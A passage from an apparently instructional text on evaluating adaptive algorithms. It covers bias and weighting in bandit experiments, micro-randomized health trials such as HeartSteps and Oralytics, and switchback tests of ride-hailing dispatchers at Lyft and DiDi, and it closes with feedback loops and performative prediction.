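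although the true mean is 0.5. Every draw was fair. The error comes from the stopping rule, which leaves a low first result uncorrected but dilutes a high one with more data.

An algorithm that favours whatever has worked so far has a similar effect. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. Participants in the first half had an equal chance of getting either treatment. Those in the second half had a 90 percent chance of getting whichever treatment had the higher average so far. The final average for a treatment was too low, for the same reason as in the example. The bias is only about a sixth of a standard error here, but algorithms that abandon an option faster can produce a larger one.

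### Exploration, logged probabilities and weights

Analysts can remove the bias in the first example if the rule sometimes draws again after a 0. Suppose it always draws again after a 1, and does so with probability 0.2 after a 0. A second draw that follows a 0 then counts five times (1/0.2), because it also represents the four times out of five when there was no second draw. Adding the first result to the weighted second one and dividing by two gives an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the plain average.

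This is the importance sampling used in off-policy evaluation, but with probabilities that change as the algorithm learns. The same overlap condition applies, so the algorithm must keep a minimum probability of taking every action, and the system must log the probability it used at every decision. PEARL sometimes chose messages at random so that every message remained possible. HeartSteps keeps its sending probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so no decision gets a weight above 5. But because HeartSteps makes five decisions a day, the lower limit means that a user whom the suggestions only annoy still gets about one a day.

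Weighting adds noise here too. In the example, a 0 followed by a 1 gives an estimate of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, although the mean of a source that produces only 0s and 1s can't exceed 1. In their simulated trial, Hadad and colleagues also found that weighting removed the bias, but the errors no longer followed the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume. The estimate for a treatment was precise in runs where the treatment did well early and noisy in runs where it did badly, so the errors across all runs were extreme more often than a bell curve predicts.

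Their remedy starts with a score for each decision, built like the doubly robust estimator. Write $e_t(a)$ for the logged probability of action $a$ at time $t$, and $\hat{m}_t(a)$ for a prediction of its reward based only on earlier data:

$$\hat{\Gamma}_t(a) = \hat{m}_t(a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = a\}}{e_t(a)}\left(R_t - \hat{m}_t(a)\right), \qquad \hat{Q}(a) = \frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat{\Gamma}_t(a)}{\sum_t h_t}$$

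The second set of weights, $h_t$, gives less influence to decisions where the action was unlikely. If the predictions are good, the variance of each score is roughly proportional to $1/e_t(a)$, so with $h_t = \sqrt{e_t(a)}$ every decision contributes about the same variance, whatever path the algorithm took. The errors then approach a normal distribution as the data grow, and the usual confidence intervals are valid again.

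The method cannot give a reliable estimate for an option that the algorithm tried only a few times. It also assumes that each result comes from a new person drawn from an unchanging population. That suits a trial that assigns patients one by one, but not an app that sends the same person hundreds of messages. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends the approach to algorithms that take each person's characteristics into account, and lets exploration shrink over time as long as it never reaches zero. For algorithms that update in batches, Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy proposed estimating the effect separately within each batch, where the assignment probabilities are fixed, then scaling each estimate by its uncertainty and combining the results.

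### Micro-randomized trials and the effect of one action

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by collecting data before any algorithm starts to learn. The first HeartSteps study did this with a micro-randomized trial, which randomized each participant again at every decision time. Gazi and colleagues report that the app sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 60 percent and that the team measured steps over the following 30 minutes. With five decisions a day, 37 people over 42 days supply up to 7,770 randomized decisions. These provide far more information about the immediate effect of a suggestion than a trial that randomized each of the 37 people once. The design has no comparable advantage for measuring effects that take six weeks to appear, because no participant went without suggestions for that long.

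The quantity such a trial estimates is the causal excursion effect:

$$\beta_t(s) = E\left[\,Y_t(\bar{A}_{t-1}, 1) - Y_t(\bar{A}_{t-1}, 0) \;\middle|\; I_t = 1,\, S_t = s\right]$$

Here $Y_t$ is the step count over the next 30 minutes, and $\bar{A}_{t-1}$ is the series of decisions the trial has already made for that person. $I_t = 1$ means the person is available, which someone who is driving, for example, is not. The effect is called an excursion because it compares two one-time departures from the trial's schedule, sending now and not sending now, and averages over the histories the schedule produced.

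The estimated effect of a suggestion depends on how often the trial sends them. The first HeartSteps study estimated the effect of one more suggestion on people who were already getting about three a day. Since people responded less as the study went on, the same suggestion might have a larger effect in a trial that sent one a week.

A learning algorithm can also set the randomization probabilities in a micro-randomized trial, as in later versions of HeartSteps, but the analysis must then use the logged probabilities. Suppose that without a suggestion people walk 500 steps when they are out and 200 when they are at home, and that a suggestion always adds 50. If the algorithm sends a suggestion with probability 0.8 when they are out and 0.2 when they are at home, and the two situations are equally common, the average is 490 steps after a suggestion and 260 otherwise. The raw difference of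 230 is mostly due to where people were. Weighting each decision by the inverse of the logged probability of the action taken corrects the estimate to 50.

### The action, the algorithm and the final policy

Researchers may want to know the average effect of one action, the effect of the algorithm over the whole period in which it was learning, or the effect of the policy it ended with. These can differ widely. Suppose a prompt increases tooth-brushing by 10 seconds in the evening, reduces it by 8 seconds in the morning, and has no lasting effect. An algorithm sends prompts half the time for 35 days. For the next 35 days, having learned the pattern, it sends them with probability 0.8 in the evening and 0.2 in the morning. The average effect of one prompt, counting mornings and evenings equally, is 1 second. Compared with never prompting, the learning algorithm adds 1.85 seconds per session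 over the 70 days, and the policy it ended with adds 3.2 seconds per session.

Logged randomization is enough to estimate the first figure. The most direct way to estimate the second is to compare people who have the algorithm with people who don't, as PEARL did. To estimate the third, a team can apply off-policy evaluation to the log. A better way is to freeze the final policy and test it on new people, as the second study of the volume tutor for children did.

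A single deployment is rarely ideal for all three. Gazi and colleagues point out that earning the most reward during a deployment and learning the most for later often require opposite strategies. If an algorithm quickly settles on the action that seems best, it serves its current users but collects little data on the actions it rejected.

### When participants share one algorithm

Many systems, including PEARL but not HeartSteps, pool everyone's data because one person supplies too little. Pooling makes participants statistically dependent even if they never meet. If the first few people happen to respond well to messages, the algorithm will send more messages to everyone after them. That chance result then affects the whole trial, and averaging over participants does not remove its effect the way it would if they were independent.

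Zhang, Janson, Murphy and others have worked out when standard estimates remain valid under shared learning. According to Gazi and colleagues' summary, the distribution of the estimates can still approach a bell curve as the number of participants grows, but its variance is larger than it would be if participants were independent. A standard error that ignores the shared learning is therefore likely to be too small. This matters for PEARL as well, because its 60 days produced only one series of learned policies. The trial measured how that series performed, but a second run of the same algorithm might have learned different policies.

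The results also require the probability of each action to change smoothly with the algorithm's estimates. Thompson sampling, a popular method on which HeartSteps is based, can violate this condition. It takes each action with the current estimated probability that the action is best. If messages make no difference, the estimated effect and its uncertainty shrink together, so this probability need not settle on one value. It might be 0.1 in one run and 0.9 in another, however many people take part. Designers can avoid this by making the probability a smooth function of the estimated benefit.

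### Testing whether personalization exceeds chance

Developers often judge whether an algorithm has learned by plotting its forecasts for each user. Some of these graphs will look convincing by luck, because the algorithm acts partly at random and learns from noisy results. For example, if the forecasts for one person always favour sending a suggestion, the algorithm may have learned that suggestions help that person, or the pattern may be due to chance.

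Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (*Did we personalize?*, 2023) developed a test for this using data from later versions of HeartSteps. They scored each user by the share of days on which the forecast favoured sending, and counted a user as a candidate if that share was at least 90 percent or at most 10 percent. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 qualified.

The team then simulated each user as if suggestions had no effect. They fitted a model of the person's step counts and set the effect of a suggestion to zero, but kept the person's recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in steps. They reran the learning algorithm on these simulated users 500 times and counted the candidates in each rerun. To test whether forecasts depended on a particular feature of a user's situation, they used the same method but removed only that feature's influence on the effect.

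| Pattern in the forecasts | Users who showed it | Result of the 500 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always favour the same choice | 18 of 63 | About 20 percent had a more extreme count |
| Nearly always favour sending | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Depend on how variable recent steps were | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
| Depend on being at home or work | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
| Depend on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | Counts were typically higher |

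The first two rows seem to conflict, probably because HeartSteps subtracts an estimate of delayed harm before it forecasts a benefit. If suggestions do nothing, its forecasts will tend to be negative, and many simulated users will seem better off without suggestions. Every rerun had more than one such user, while the real trial had only one. Counting these users together with those for whom sending looked worthwhile hid the unusually large size of the second group. The one-sided count, which includes only the second group, is more informative, but the team adopted it to refine the first result, so a future study should specify it in advance.

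Of the 18 individual candidates, 13 had scores that their own reruns almost never matched. The other five scores could plausibly be due to chance.

These results are evidence that the algorithm detected real patterns, but some of the patterns may not call for personalization. For most of the users whose forecasts depended on step variability, suggestions looked more useful when recent steps had been steady, so a fixed rule for everyone might capture much of that pattern. The test also depends on the model of step counts being right, and it cannot show that anyone walked more because the algorithm adapted to them.

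### Oralytics

Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth well, shows how these issues affect a whole trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's first trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant used a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. The algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, or 140 times per person. The trial enrolled 79 people, but the analysis covered only 72 because an engineering fault spoiled the other seven people's data.

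Two constraints determined the design. First, the team had to register the algorithm in advance and not change it during the trial, so they also specified what the software would do when something went wrong. For example, if the system could not build a schedule of prompts, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5, which kept the probabilities known. Second, data were scarce because only about five participants joined every two weeks, so the algorithm pooled everyone's data when it updated each Sunday. It set its probabilities with a smooth function, which makes the pooled data easier to analyse.

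Trella and colleagues later tested the choice to pool by running the trial 500 times in a simulator fitted to its data. Brushing quality, measured in seconds, averaged 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 with a separate algorithm for each person. The difference is statistically clear, but a third of a second has little practical value, and there was no clear difference among the participants who brushed least. Pooling also complicates the later analysis, so the case for it is weaker than Trella and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it was worthwhile.

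The team also applied the resampling test to 16 combinations of time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and app use. It found good evidence that the algorithm had learned to prompt in the evening when someone had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts, and had not opened the app the day before. There was similar evidence that it had learned not to prompt in the morning when someone was already brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts, and had opened the app. In another case, the forecasts had risen steadily through the trial, but reruns in which prompts had no true benefit produced a similar pattern. The test does not measure whether the prompts improved brushing. The trial's planned main analysis addresses that question, but the paper does not include it.

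Many of the prompts came too late to help. The app timed them using the brushing times that participants gave at the start, and never updated those times. *SigmaScheduling* (Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) found that for nearly a quarter of participants, at least 30 percent of brushing sessions began before the app's decision point. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that participants brushed before the prompt in 47.6 percent of 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session.

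Prompts that arrive after the person has brushed dilute the estimated effect. If a timely prompt added 10 seconds of brushing, a late one added nothing, and about half were late, the average effect would be about 5 seconds. Researchers could limit the analysis to half-days when the person had not yet brushed by the scheduled time. The app set that time whether or not it sent a prompt, so the restriction would not unbalance the comparison.

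The second phase, a randomized controlled trial lasting up to 135 days per person, changes what the system learns. Gullapalli and colleagues report that it sends prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns only when to send them. For each person, it predicts the next brushing time $\hat{\mu}_t$ and the uncertainty $\hat{\sigma}_t$ of that prediction, and schedules the prompt at

$$I_t = \hat{\mu}_t - \alpha\,\hat{\sigma}_t$$

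so that people with irregular habits get earlier prompts. Among the 20 participants who had finished by April 20, 2026, brushing followed within three hours of the scheduled time in 58.8 percent of the half-days with brushing. The times participants had given themselves would have achieved 48.8 percent. There was no significant improvement for narrower windows, and the team has not yet reported whether people brush better.

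Even the timing result may be too favourable. The app sent prompts at the learned times and none at the times participants had given. If a prompt leads someone to brush soon afterwards, the learned time will look like a better prediction than it was. Because the trial randomized prompts, researchers could check for this by comparing the two schedules on only the half-days when the app sent no prompt.

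### What must be stored to rerun the algorithm

Weighted estimates and resampling tests both depend on an accurate record of what the algorithm did. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) recommend storing every input exactly as the algorithm received it, each decision and outcome, the model's parameters before and after every update, the random seeds, and the code version. Data from phones and sensors should carry the device's own timestamp, because a server can receive them hours later.

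HeartSteps shows why it matters to log the algorithm's inputs. Recent step counts sometimes failed to arrive before a decision, so the algorithm used estimates instead. The system did not log these estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them in the database. Nobody can reconstruct those decisions exactly, and the personalization test had to rerun the algorithm on step counts that were sometimes unavailable when the original decisions were made.

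The teams behind Oralytics and MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, avoided this by replaying their algorithms. After each update, they recalculated the model's parameters from the stored data and confirmed that they matched the parameters in use. During their pilot study, the MiWaves developers also found a bug that made the algorithm use the wrong time of day. They fixed it before the study ended and gave the new code its own version number, so analysts can tell which decisions came from the faulty version.

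## Testing systems in which one user's treatment affects another's

The trials of exercise messages and programming lessons could randomize individuals because one person's treatment had little effect on anyone else. But users of ride-hailing, delivery and rental platforms compete for the same drivers, couriers or rooms. When one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, researchers call it interference.

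Suppose a city has 100 available drivers and 120 ride requests. To test a new matching algorithm, the company randomly assigns 60 requests to it and 60 to the old one. The new algorithm assigns drivers faster and serves 56 of its requests, which leaves drivers for only 44 of the others. It appears 27 percent better (56/44 ≈ 1.27), but the city gets 100 rides with either algorithm, because both keep every driver busy. A larger test would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

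The company needs to know what would happen if everyone had the new system, compared with no one having it. Write $Y_i(w_1, \ldots, w_n)$ for user $i$'s outcome when $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ are the treatments of all $n$ users. The total effect is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\left[Y_i(1,1,\ldots,1) - Y_i(0,0,\ldots,0)\right]$$

An ordinary split test never observes either of these conditions, since half of the users always have the other system.

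Interference can also hide a real benefit, as *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes at the ride-hailing company Lyft. When a split test gives only some riders an algorithm that spreads drivers better around a city, riders in both groups benefit. If using the algorithm for everyone would raise the share of requests served from 80 to 90 percent, the test might show 85 percent in each group, making the algorithm appear to have no effect.

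### Randomizing regions, clusters or both sides of a market

A ride-hailing company can randomize whole cities, since drivers in one city rarely serve riders in another. This removes most interference but leaves few units to compare, and the many differences between cities add noise. Randomizing neighbourhoods would provide more units, but drivers move between them, so the treatment in one neighbourhood can affect results in another.

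Clusters can also consist of close competitors. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, used past data to group similar Airbnb listings and randomized treatment by group. Guests mostly compare similar listings, so much of the competition stays within a group.

In some markets, randomizing the scarcer side is enough. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) summarizes earlier theory showing that randomizing customers gives an unbiased estimate when customers are very scarce, as does randomizing listings when listings are very scarce. In the example with 100 drivers, randomizing drivers would give the correct result of one ride per driver in both groups.

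When neither customers nor listings are clearly scarce, a platform can randomize both. A new fee, for instance, might apply only when a treated customer views a treated listing. The standard estimate from this design is too high when the effect is small. The Double Diagonal method compares treated customers viewing treated listings with untreated customers viewing untreated ones, and uses the mixed pairs for a correction. Its estimate is too low when the effect is small, so calculating both estimates gives a rough range for the true effect if the market resembles the model behind these results.

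Researchers can also correct an ordinary split test afterwards. In *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias via Shadow Prices*, Bright, Delarue and Lobel (2025) value each user by a shadow price, the amount by which the market's total would rise if one more such user arrived. In the example, another request adds no rides because no driver is free, so requests in both groups have a shadow price of zero and the estimated effect is zero. This approach suits platforms that match users by solving an explicit optimization problem.

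The choice of design depends on what the system acts on and how quickly its effects appear. A fee can differ from one pair of users to the next, so a platform can randomize both sides of the market. A system that assigns drivers to requests acts on all the drivers in a city at once, so the company has to randomize whole cities or time periods. Randomizing time periods works well for effects that appear within hours, but effects that take months require randomizing by region. Delarue and Karakolios (2025), in *Pricing Experiments in Matching Marketplaces under Interference*, also review designs that combine clusters in space with clusters in time.

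### Switchback experiments and carryover

A switchback experiment alternates a whole market between two systems over successive periods. Everyone in the market uses the same system at any given time, so users of one system cannot take drivers from users of the other. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the method to studies from around 1940 that alternated the diets of dairy cows to compare milk yields. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018) described its use at the delivery company DoorDash, which switched its dispatch system back and forth in particular regions.

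The main weakness of tests that alternate between systems is carryover, where the system used in one period affects outcomes in the next. Hu and Wager give the example of a dispatcher that keeps drivers near places where riders will soon need them. When the test switches to a simple nearest-driver rule, that rule starts with well-placed drivers and looks better than it is. It then leaves drivers badly placed, so the better dispatcher looks worse than it is when the test switches back.

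Suppose a new dispatcher would serve 10 percentage points more requests if left on permanently, entirely because it puts drivers in better places. After each switch, the market moves gradually to its new level, with 37 percent of the gap left after one hour and 5 percent after three. If the test alternates strictly between the two systems, it would give these results:

| Length of each period | Data discarded after each switch | Effect the test would measure | Periods in four weeks |
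|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | 0.2 points | 1,344 |
| 1 hour | None | 0.8 points | 672 |
| 3 hours | None | 4.0 points | 224 |
| 4 hours | None | 5.2 points | 168 |
| 4 hours | First 2 hours | 8.9 points | 168 |
| 12 hours | None | 8.3 points | 56 |

Longer periods reduce the bias but make the estimate noisier. All the rides in a period share the same weather, concerts and road closures, so thousands of rides may provide little more information than one ride. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) likewise notes that switchback tests can produce many observations but few independent treatment assignments. Going from one-hour to four-hour periods cuts the number of periods to a quarter and roughly doubles the standard error.

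Analysts call the discarded time after a switch the burn-in. Hu and Wager work out how its length $b$, the period length $l$ and the total length of the test $T$ affect the error. Apart from terms that are negligible with many periods, the bias is at most

$$C\,\frac{e^{-b/t_{\text{mix}}}}{l-b} + \Psi\,\frac{b}{l}$$

and the variance grows roughly in proportion to $l/T$. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ describes how long the market takes to forget the previous system, and is one hour in the example. The part with $e^{-b/t_{\text{mix}}}$ is the carryover bias, which shrinks quickly as the burn-in lengthens. The part with $\Psi$, the largest difference in the effect between any two times, is the price of throwing data away. If the market always switches at 8 a.m. and the team discards two hours, the result says nothing about the morning rush.

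Carryover also reduces the benefit of running a test longer. Without carryover, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of the test, so a team can halve the error by running the test four times as long. If there is carryover and the team estimates the effect over the whole test with an ordinary comparison of averages, the error is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $1/T^{1/3}$, and halving it can take a test eight times as long. Discarding burn-in data nearly restores the faster rate if the effect in the discarded hours is similar to the effect in the rest of the test.

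Hu and Wager also found a way to estimate the effect over all hours at nearly the faster rate. If a coin toss picks the system at the start of each period, about half the periods keep the system from the period before. The early data from those periods has no carryover from the other system, so the analyst counts it about twice to make up for the early data discarded after switches.

The schedule of switches can also introduce errors. A day contains an even number of half-hour, one-hour or three-hour periods, so strict alternation gives each system the same times of day throughout the test, and one system might get every rush hour. Choosing the system for each period by coin toss prevents this on average, but *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) points out that switches still occur only at fixed times, which can coincide with other experiments or operating routines. It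 proposes periods of random length. For tests in many places at once, *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) suggests balancing the schedules across places, which reduces noise while still allowing for carryover.

### Lyft's matching algorithm

Every few seconds, Lyft matches waiting riders with available drivers by choosing the set of matches with the highest total score. Azagirre and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the scores. Their algorithm estimates $V(s)$, the amount an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. and one earns \$300 and the other \$150, the estimate is \$225.

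Leaving out cancellations, the score of a match is the fare plus the change in the driver's prospects:

$$\Delta = r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $d$ the length of the trip and $s'$ the driver's situation at the destination. Suppose a driver's current prospects are worth \$100. A \$20 trip to a suburb where they are worth \$70 scores −\$10, if we ignore discounting. A \$15 trip to a busy district where they are worth \$120 scores \$35, so the algorithm prefers it despite the lower fare. After each match, the algorithm updates its estimate for the starting point:

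$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\Delta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A driver who waits without a fare lowers the estimate for that place. These updates happen continuously while the system is in service, so this is online learning. In Miami, the estimates rose around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce.

Lyft tested the algorithm in 2021 with a switchback experiment across all its markets. In the simplified schedule that Azagirre and colleagues present, one system, chosen at random, runs in one period and the other runs in the next. The second week swaps the two systems, so each runs once in every slot of the week. Each region has its own random schedule. The team discarded data from just before and after each switch.

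Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new algorithm was switched on, because the algorithm can move drivers only by assigning them trips that riders have requested. The team concluded that it needed periods of more than four hours, which is unusually long for Lyft, and correspondingly longer tests.

With the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent. Rider cancellations fell by 3 percent, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the added revenue at more than \$30 million a year.

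These outcomes are more convincing than a rise in the reward would be, because the algorithm was trained on driver earnings rather than on availability, cancellations or ratings. But the 13 percent is a relative reduction, so if 10 percent of requests had previously found no driver, 8.7 percent would now. Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, give neither the starting rates nor confidence intervals. The revenue figure is weaker evidence than the measured changes because it is a projection from unpublished models.

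### DiDi's dispatcher and hold control

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, deployed a similar dispatcher outside China. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes this dispatcher, which also learns the value of each location from live trips. It scores each match by combining the fare, the change in location value, a penalty for factors such as a long pickup distance, and the probability that the trip will be completed. In simulations, the best settings started the day with most of the weight on fares and shifted it towards location values as the algorithm gathered data.

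The team compared it with a dispatcher that ignored future trips, switching between the two every three hours for two weeks in five cities. Driver income rose by 1.34 percent on average, but this average is weighted by each city's number of requests, and 86 percent of requests came from the two largest cities.

| City | Requests (millions) | Change in driver income | Change in completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
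| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |

The average gain in income is 0.58 percent when each city is weighted equally. Completion rates fell in the two smallest cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that sending the nearest driver already works well where drivers and riders are sparse. The results table has no measure of uncertainty, so the declines could be due to chance, but the test gives little reason to use the system in small cities.

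DiDi then deployed the dispatcher fully in one large city in late December 2021. The team used synthetic difference-in-differences to compare that city with 36 others nearby. This method weights the other cities so that their combined trend before the launch resembles the treated city's, then uses their later trend to predict what would have happened without the launch. The treated city did about 5.3 percent better than predicted.

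Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues attribute part of the larger gain to switchbacks' tendency to underestimate long-term effects. This is plausible, since in the carryover example, three-hour periods with no discarded data would turn a true gain of 3.4 percent into a measured 1.3 percent. The 5.3 percent gain is not directly comparable with the switchback result, though, because it refers to an undisclosed mixture of measures. A local event could also explain some of the difference, because only one city was treated and the launch took place during the holidays. The team considered it too early for a firm conclusion.

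DiDi's newer systems control when to match drivers and riders instead of whom to match. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a contextual bandit that briefly holds back a poor pairing in case a better one appears. Its reward combines completed trips, cancellations and waiting, with weights chosen by hand. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this reward with one learned by comparing completed trips with similar ones that failed. Both teams tested their systems in five Brazilian cities, using 30-minute periods.

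| System | Comparator | Length of test | Completion rate | Driver income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXHOLD | Hand-written thresholds | 21 days | +0.49% | +0.50% |
| ALIGN-HOLD | EXHOLD | 28 days | +0.57% | +0.64% |

All four gains were statistically significant and appeared in every city. But when Liu and colleagues tested a badly designed rule that held only the worst pairings for a fixed 30 seconds, the completion rate fell by 2.74 percent.

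Half-hour periods are easier to justify for holding requests than for repositioning drivers, since a hold lasts seconds and riders usually respond within minutes. Some carryover is still possible, because a request that the new system delays near the end of a period may still be waiting when the old system takes over. This would make the old system look worse and exaggerate the gain. *GenMatch* (2026), which reports on another DiDi matching system, used one-hour periods for 14 days. Repeating the comparison with periods of different lengths would show whether the estimate depends on their length.

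These tests also contain less evidence than a reader might assume from the number of requests. The ALIGN-HOLD test covered about 2.8 million requests, but it ran in five cities with 48 periods a day for 28 days, which gives at most 6,720 separate assignments. The p-values are reliable only if the analysis treats periods, not requests, as the units of randomization.

### Effects that take months or fall outside the platform

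A switchback exposes every driver and rider to both systems, so it cannot show whether one system would lead more people to join or leave. Sébastien Martin, who worked on Lyft's algorithm, told Kellogg Insight (2023) that the improvement came from using drivers better, not from more people using Lyft, but the experiment could not have detected a slow increase in users. *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments* (Feng and Bauman, 2022) describes the same problem at DoorDash, where designs that limit interference can make it harder to measure how couriers learn and adapt.

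An early gain can disappear as people slowly adjust to a change. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) found that when Uber raised its fares, drivers at first earned more per hour, so they worked longer. With more drivers on the road and fewer riders willing to pay, each driver spent a smaller share of the time carrying passengers, and hourly earnings returned to about their old level in roughly two months. A better dispatcher could cause a similar adjustment, so the 0.64 percent rise in driver income over four weeks of ALIGN-HOLD may not last.

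Company data also leave out effects on other people. Extra rides might replace trips with a rival service, by bus or on foot. More cars might slow traffic for everyone, or better matching might reduce the distance that drivers travel without passengers. In a switchback, congestion can persist into the next period, when the other system is running. Rivals may respond more slowly, and their own algorithms may learn from the change. *Dynamics of the Ride-Sourcing Market* (2023), a simulation of two platforms competing with each other and public transport, found that subsidies could raise a platform's market share, but that the share could fall when the subsidies ended.

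Measuring these effects requires running different systems in different regions for months. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Beyond A/B Testing* (2026), Lyft predicts later behaviour from short-term experiences, such as riders' waiting times and drivers' idle time, much as a surrogate index does. It uses switchbacks to check how a policy affects those experiences, and randomizes users to check how the experiences are linked to later behaviour. It then tests the whole prediction by changing a policy in some regions and not in others. These regional tests tend to have low statistical power, and the regions often followed different trends beforehand, so Lyft adds treated regions one at a time, choosing those that most improve the expected power and the match with untreated regions. The summary gives no results on how accurate the predictions have been.

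The power problem is serious, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose unrelated events typically push a city's six-month growth in rides about 4 percentage points above or below the average. By the usual rule, $n \approx 16(\sigma/\delta)^2$, detecting a 1.3 percent gain would take about 150 cities in each group. If matching cities on their past trends reduced the unexplained variation to 1 point, it would take about ten in each group.

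Long regional comparisons are more likely to detect a large change. *Transportation Technology and Gentrification* (2024) followed American metropolitan areas after ride-hailing services arrived and found that, five years later, taxi and limousine services had more than tripled their share of one-person businesses, to 3.1 percent. The study measured the arrival of a whole industry, whose effects are much easier to detect than those of a better matching algorithm.

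A company could get stronger evidence by pairing similar cities and randomly choosing which city in each pair gets the new dispatcher first. Over at least six months, it could track how many drivers join and leave, how long they work and what they earn per hour. Measuring effects on rivals and traffic would require outside data, such as competitors' trip counts, public transport use and road speeds.

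## Detecting the system's effects on the people and data it learns from

Lyft's dispatcher learns from trips that its earlier decisions produced. If better matching draws more drivers onto the road, the dispatcher also changes the market it is learning about. Any learning system that acts on people can change what it learns about in this way, so an evaluator who relies on the system's records may mistake the system's effects for facts about its users.

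### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

CHAI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a post by the Berkeley group that proposed Reward Reports, divides feedback into three types. Control feedback is the system's response to the current state, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold. Behavioural feedback is the trial and error by which a system improves its policy. Exogenous feedback occurs through the system's effects on the world outside the problem its designers specified. For example, a news recommender trained to get clicks may lead editors to write clickbait headlines, although its designers assumed the supply of articles would stay the same.

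| Type | Exercise app | Maths tutor | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Sends no message because the user has already walked 9,000 steps | Sets an easier problem after two wrong answers | Shows tents to someone who has just searched for sleeping bags |
| Behavioural | Stops sending morning messages because few users responded to them | Teaches fractions before percentages because earlier pupils learned faster that way | Ranks a product higher because many shoppers who saw it bought it |
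| Exogenous | Clinics stop phoning patients who have the app | Teachers stop setting homework on topics the tutor covers | Sellers rewrite product titles to attract clicks |

Designers build in the first two types, so evaluators mostly have to look for the third. An effect's type can depend on the system's design. Habituation to messages, for example, is part of the problem formulation in HeartSteps but not in PEARL.

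### Where a loop enters the data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. A sampling loop changes who appears in the data. If a speech recognition product works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and later versions train on even fewer of their voices. A model loop changes which cases reach the training set. For instance, a lender can observe repayment only for the people it lends to.

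In an outcome loop, a decision based on the system's prediction changes the result it was predicting. For example, a lender that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The loop closes if the lender then trains its model on that result. In a feature loop, the decision changes what the system records about a person, and in an individual loop it changes the person themselves.

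An evaluator often cannot tell from logs alone whether people's preferences have changed or only what they are shown. If people watch more football after a service recommends more of it, they may have come to like it more, or they may just be watching what the service shows them. An evaluator could check by offering users and non-users the same choice of videos outside the service.

A sampling loop can make a randomized test favour the wrong system, as *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows in a simulation. In a simpler example of the same effect, 100 casual and 100 committed users join a service every month. With the old recommender, 40 percent of casual users and 90 percent of committed users stay from one month to the next, so the service settles at about 1,167 users. A new recommender raises monthly retention to 50 percent for casual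 users and lowers it to 89 percent for committed users.

In a one-month test, the new recommender keeps 83.4 percent of users and the old one keeps 82.9 percent. If the company adopts the new one, the number of users stays above its old level for three months, then drops below it and settles at about 1,109, a loss of 5 percent. The test doesn't show this decline because its retention rate counts every departure equally, even though a committed user who leaves would have stayed for many more months. Reporting retention separately for committed users and other users would reveal the problem, if the test is large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point.

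### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the theory of predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes a day someone will spend on cookery videos, and the higher the prediction, the more of these videos it shows. The person watches for 10 minutes plus half the predicted number:

$$y = 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{y}$$

Before the service makes any predictions, the person watches for 10 minutes a day, so the first model predicts 10. The person then watches for 15. After retraining, the model predicts 15 and the person watches for 17.5. Further retraining moves the prediction towards 20, at which point the person watches for 20 minutes and the error is zero. But the system caused 10 of those 20 minutes. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy would conclude that the person already wanted to watch 20 minutes of cookery a day.

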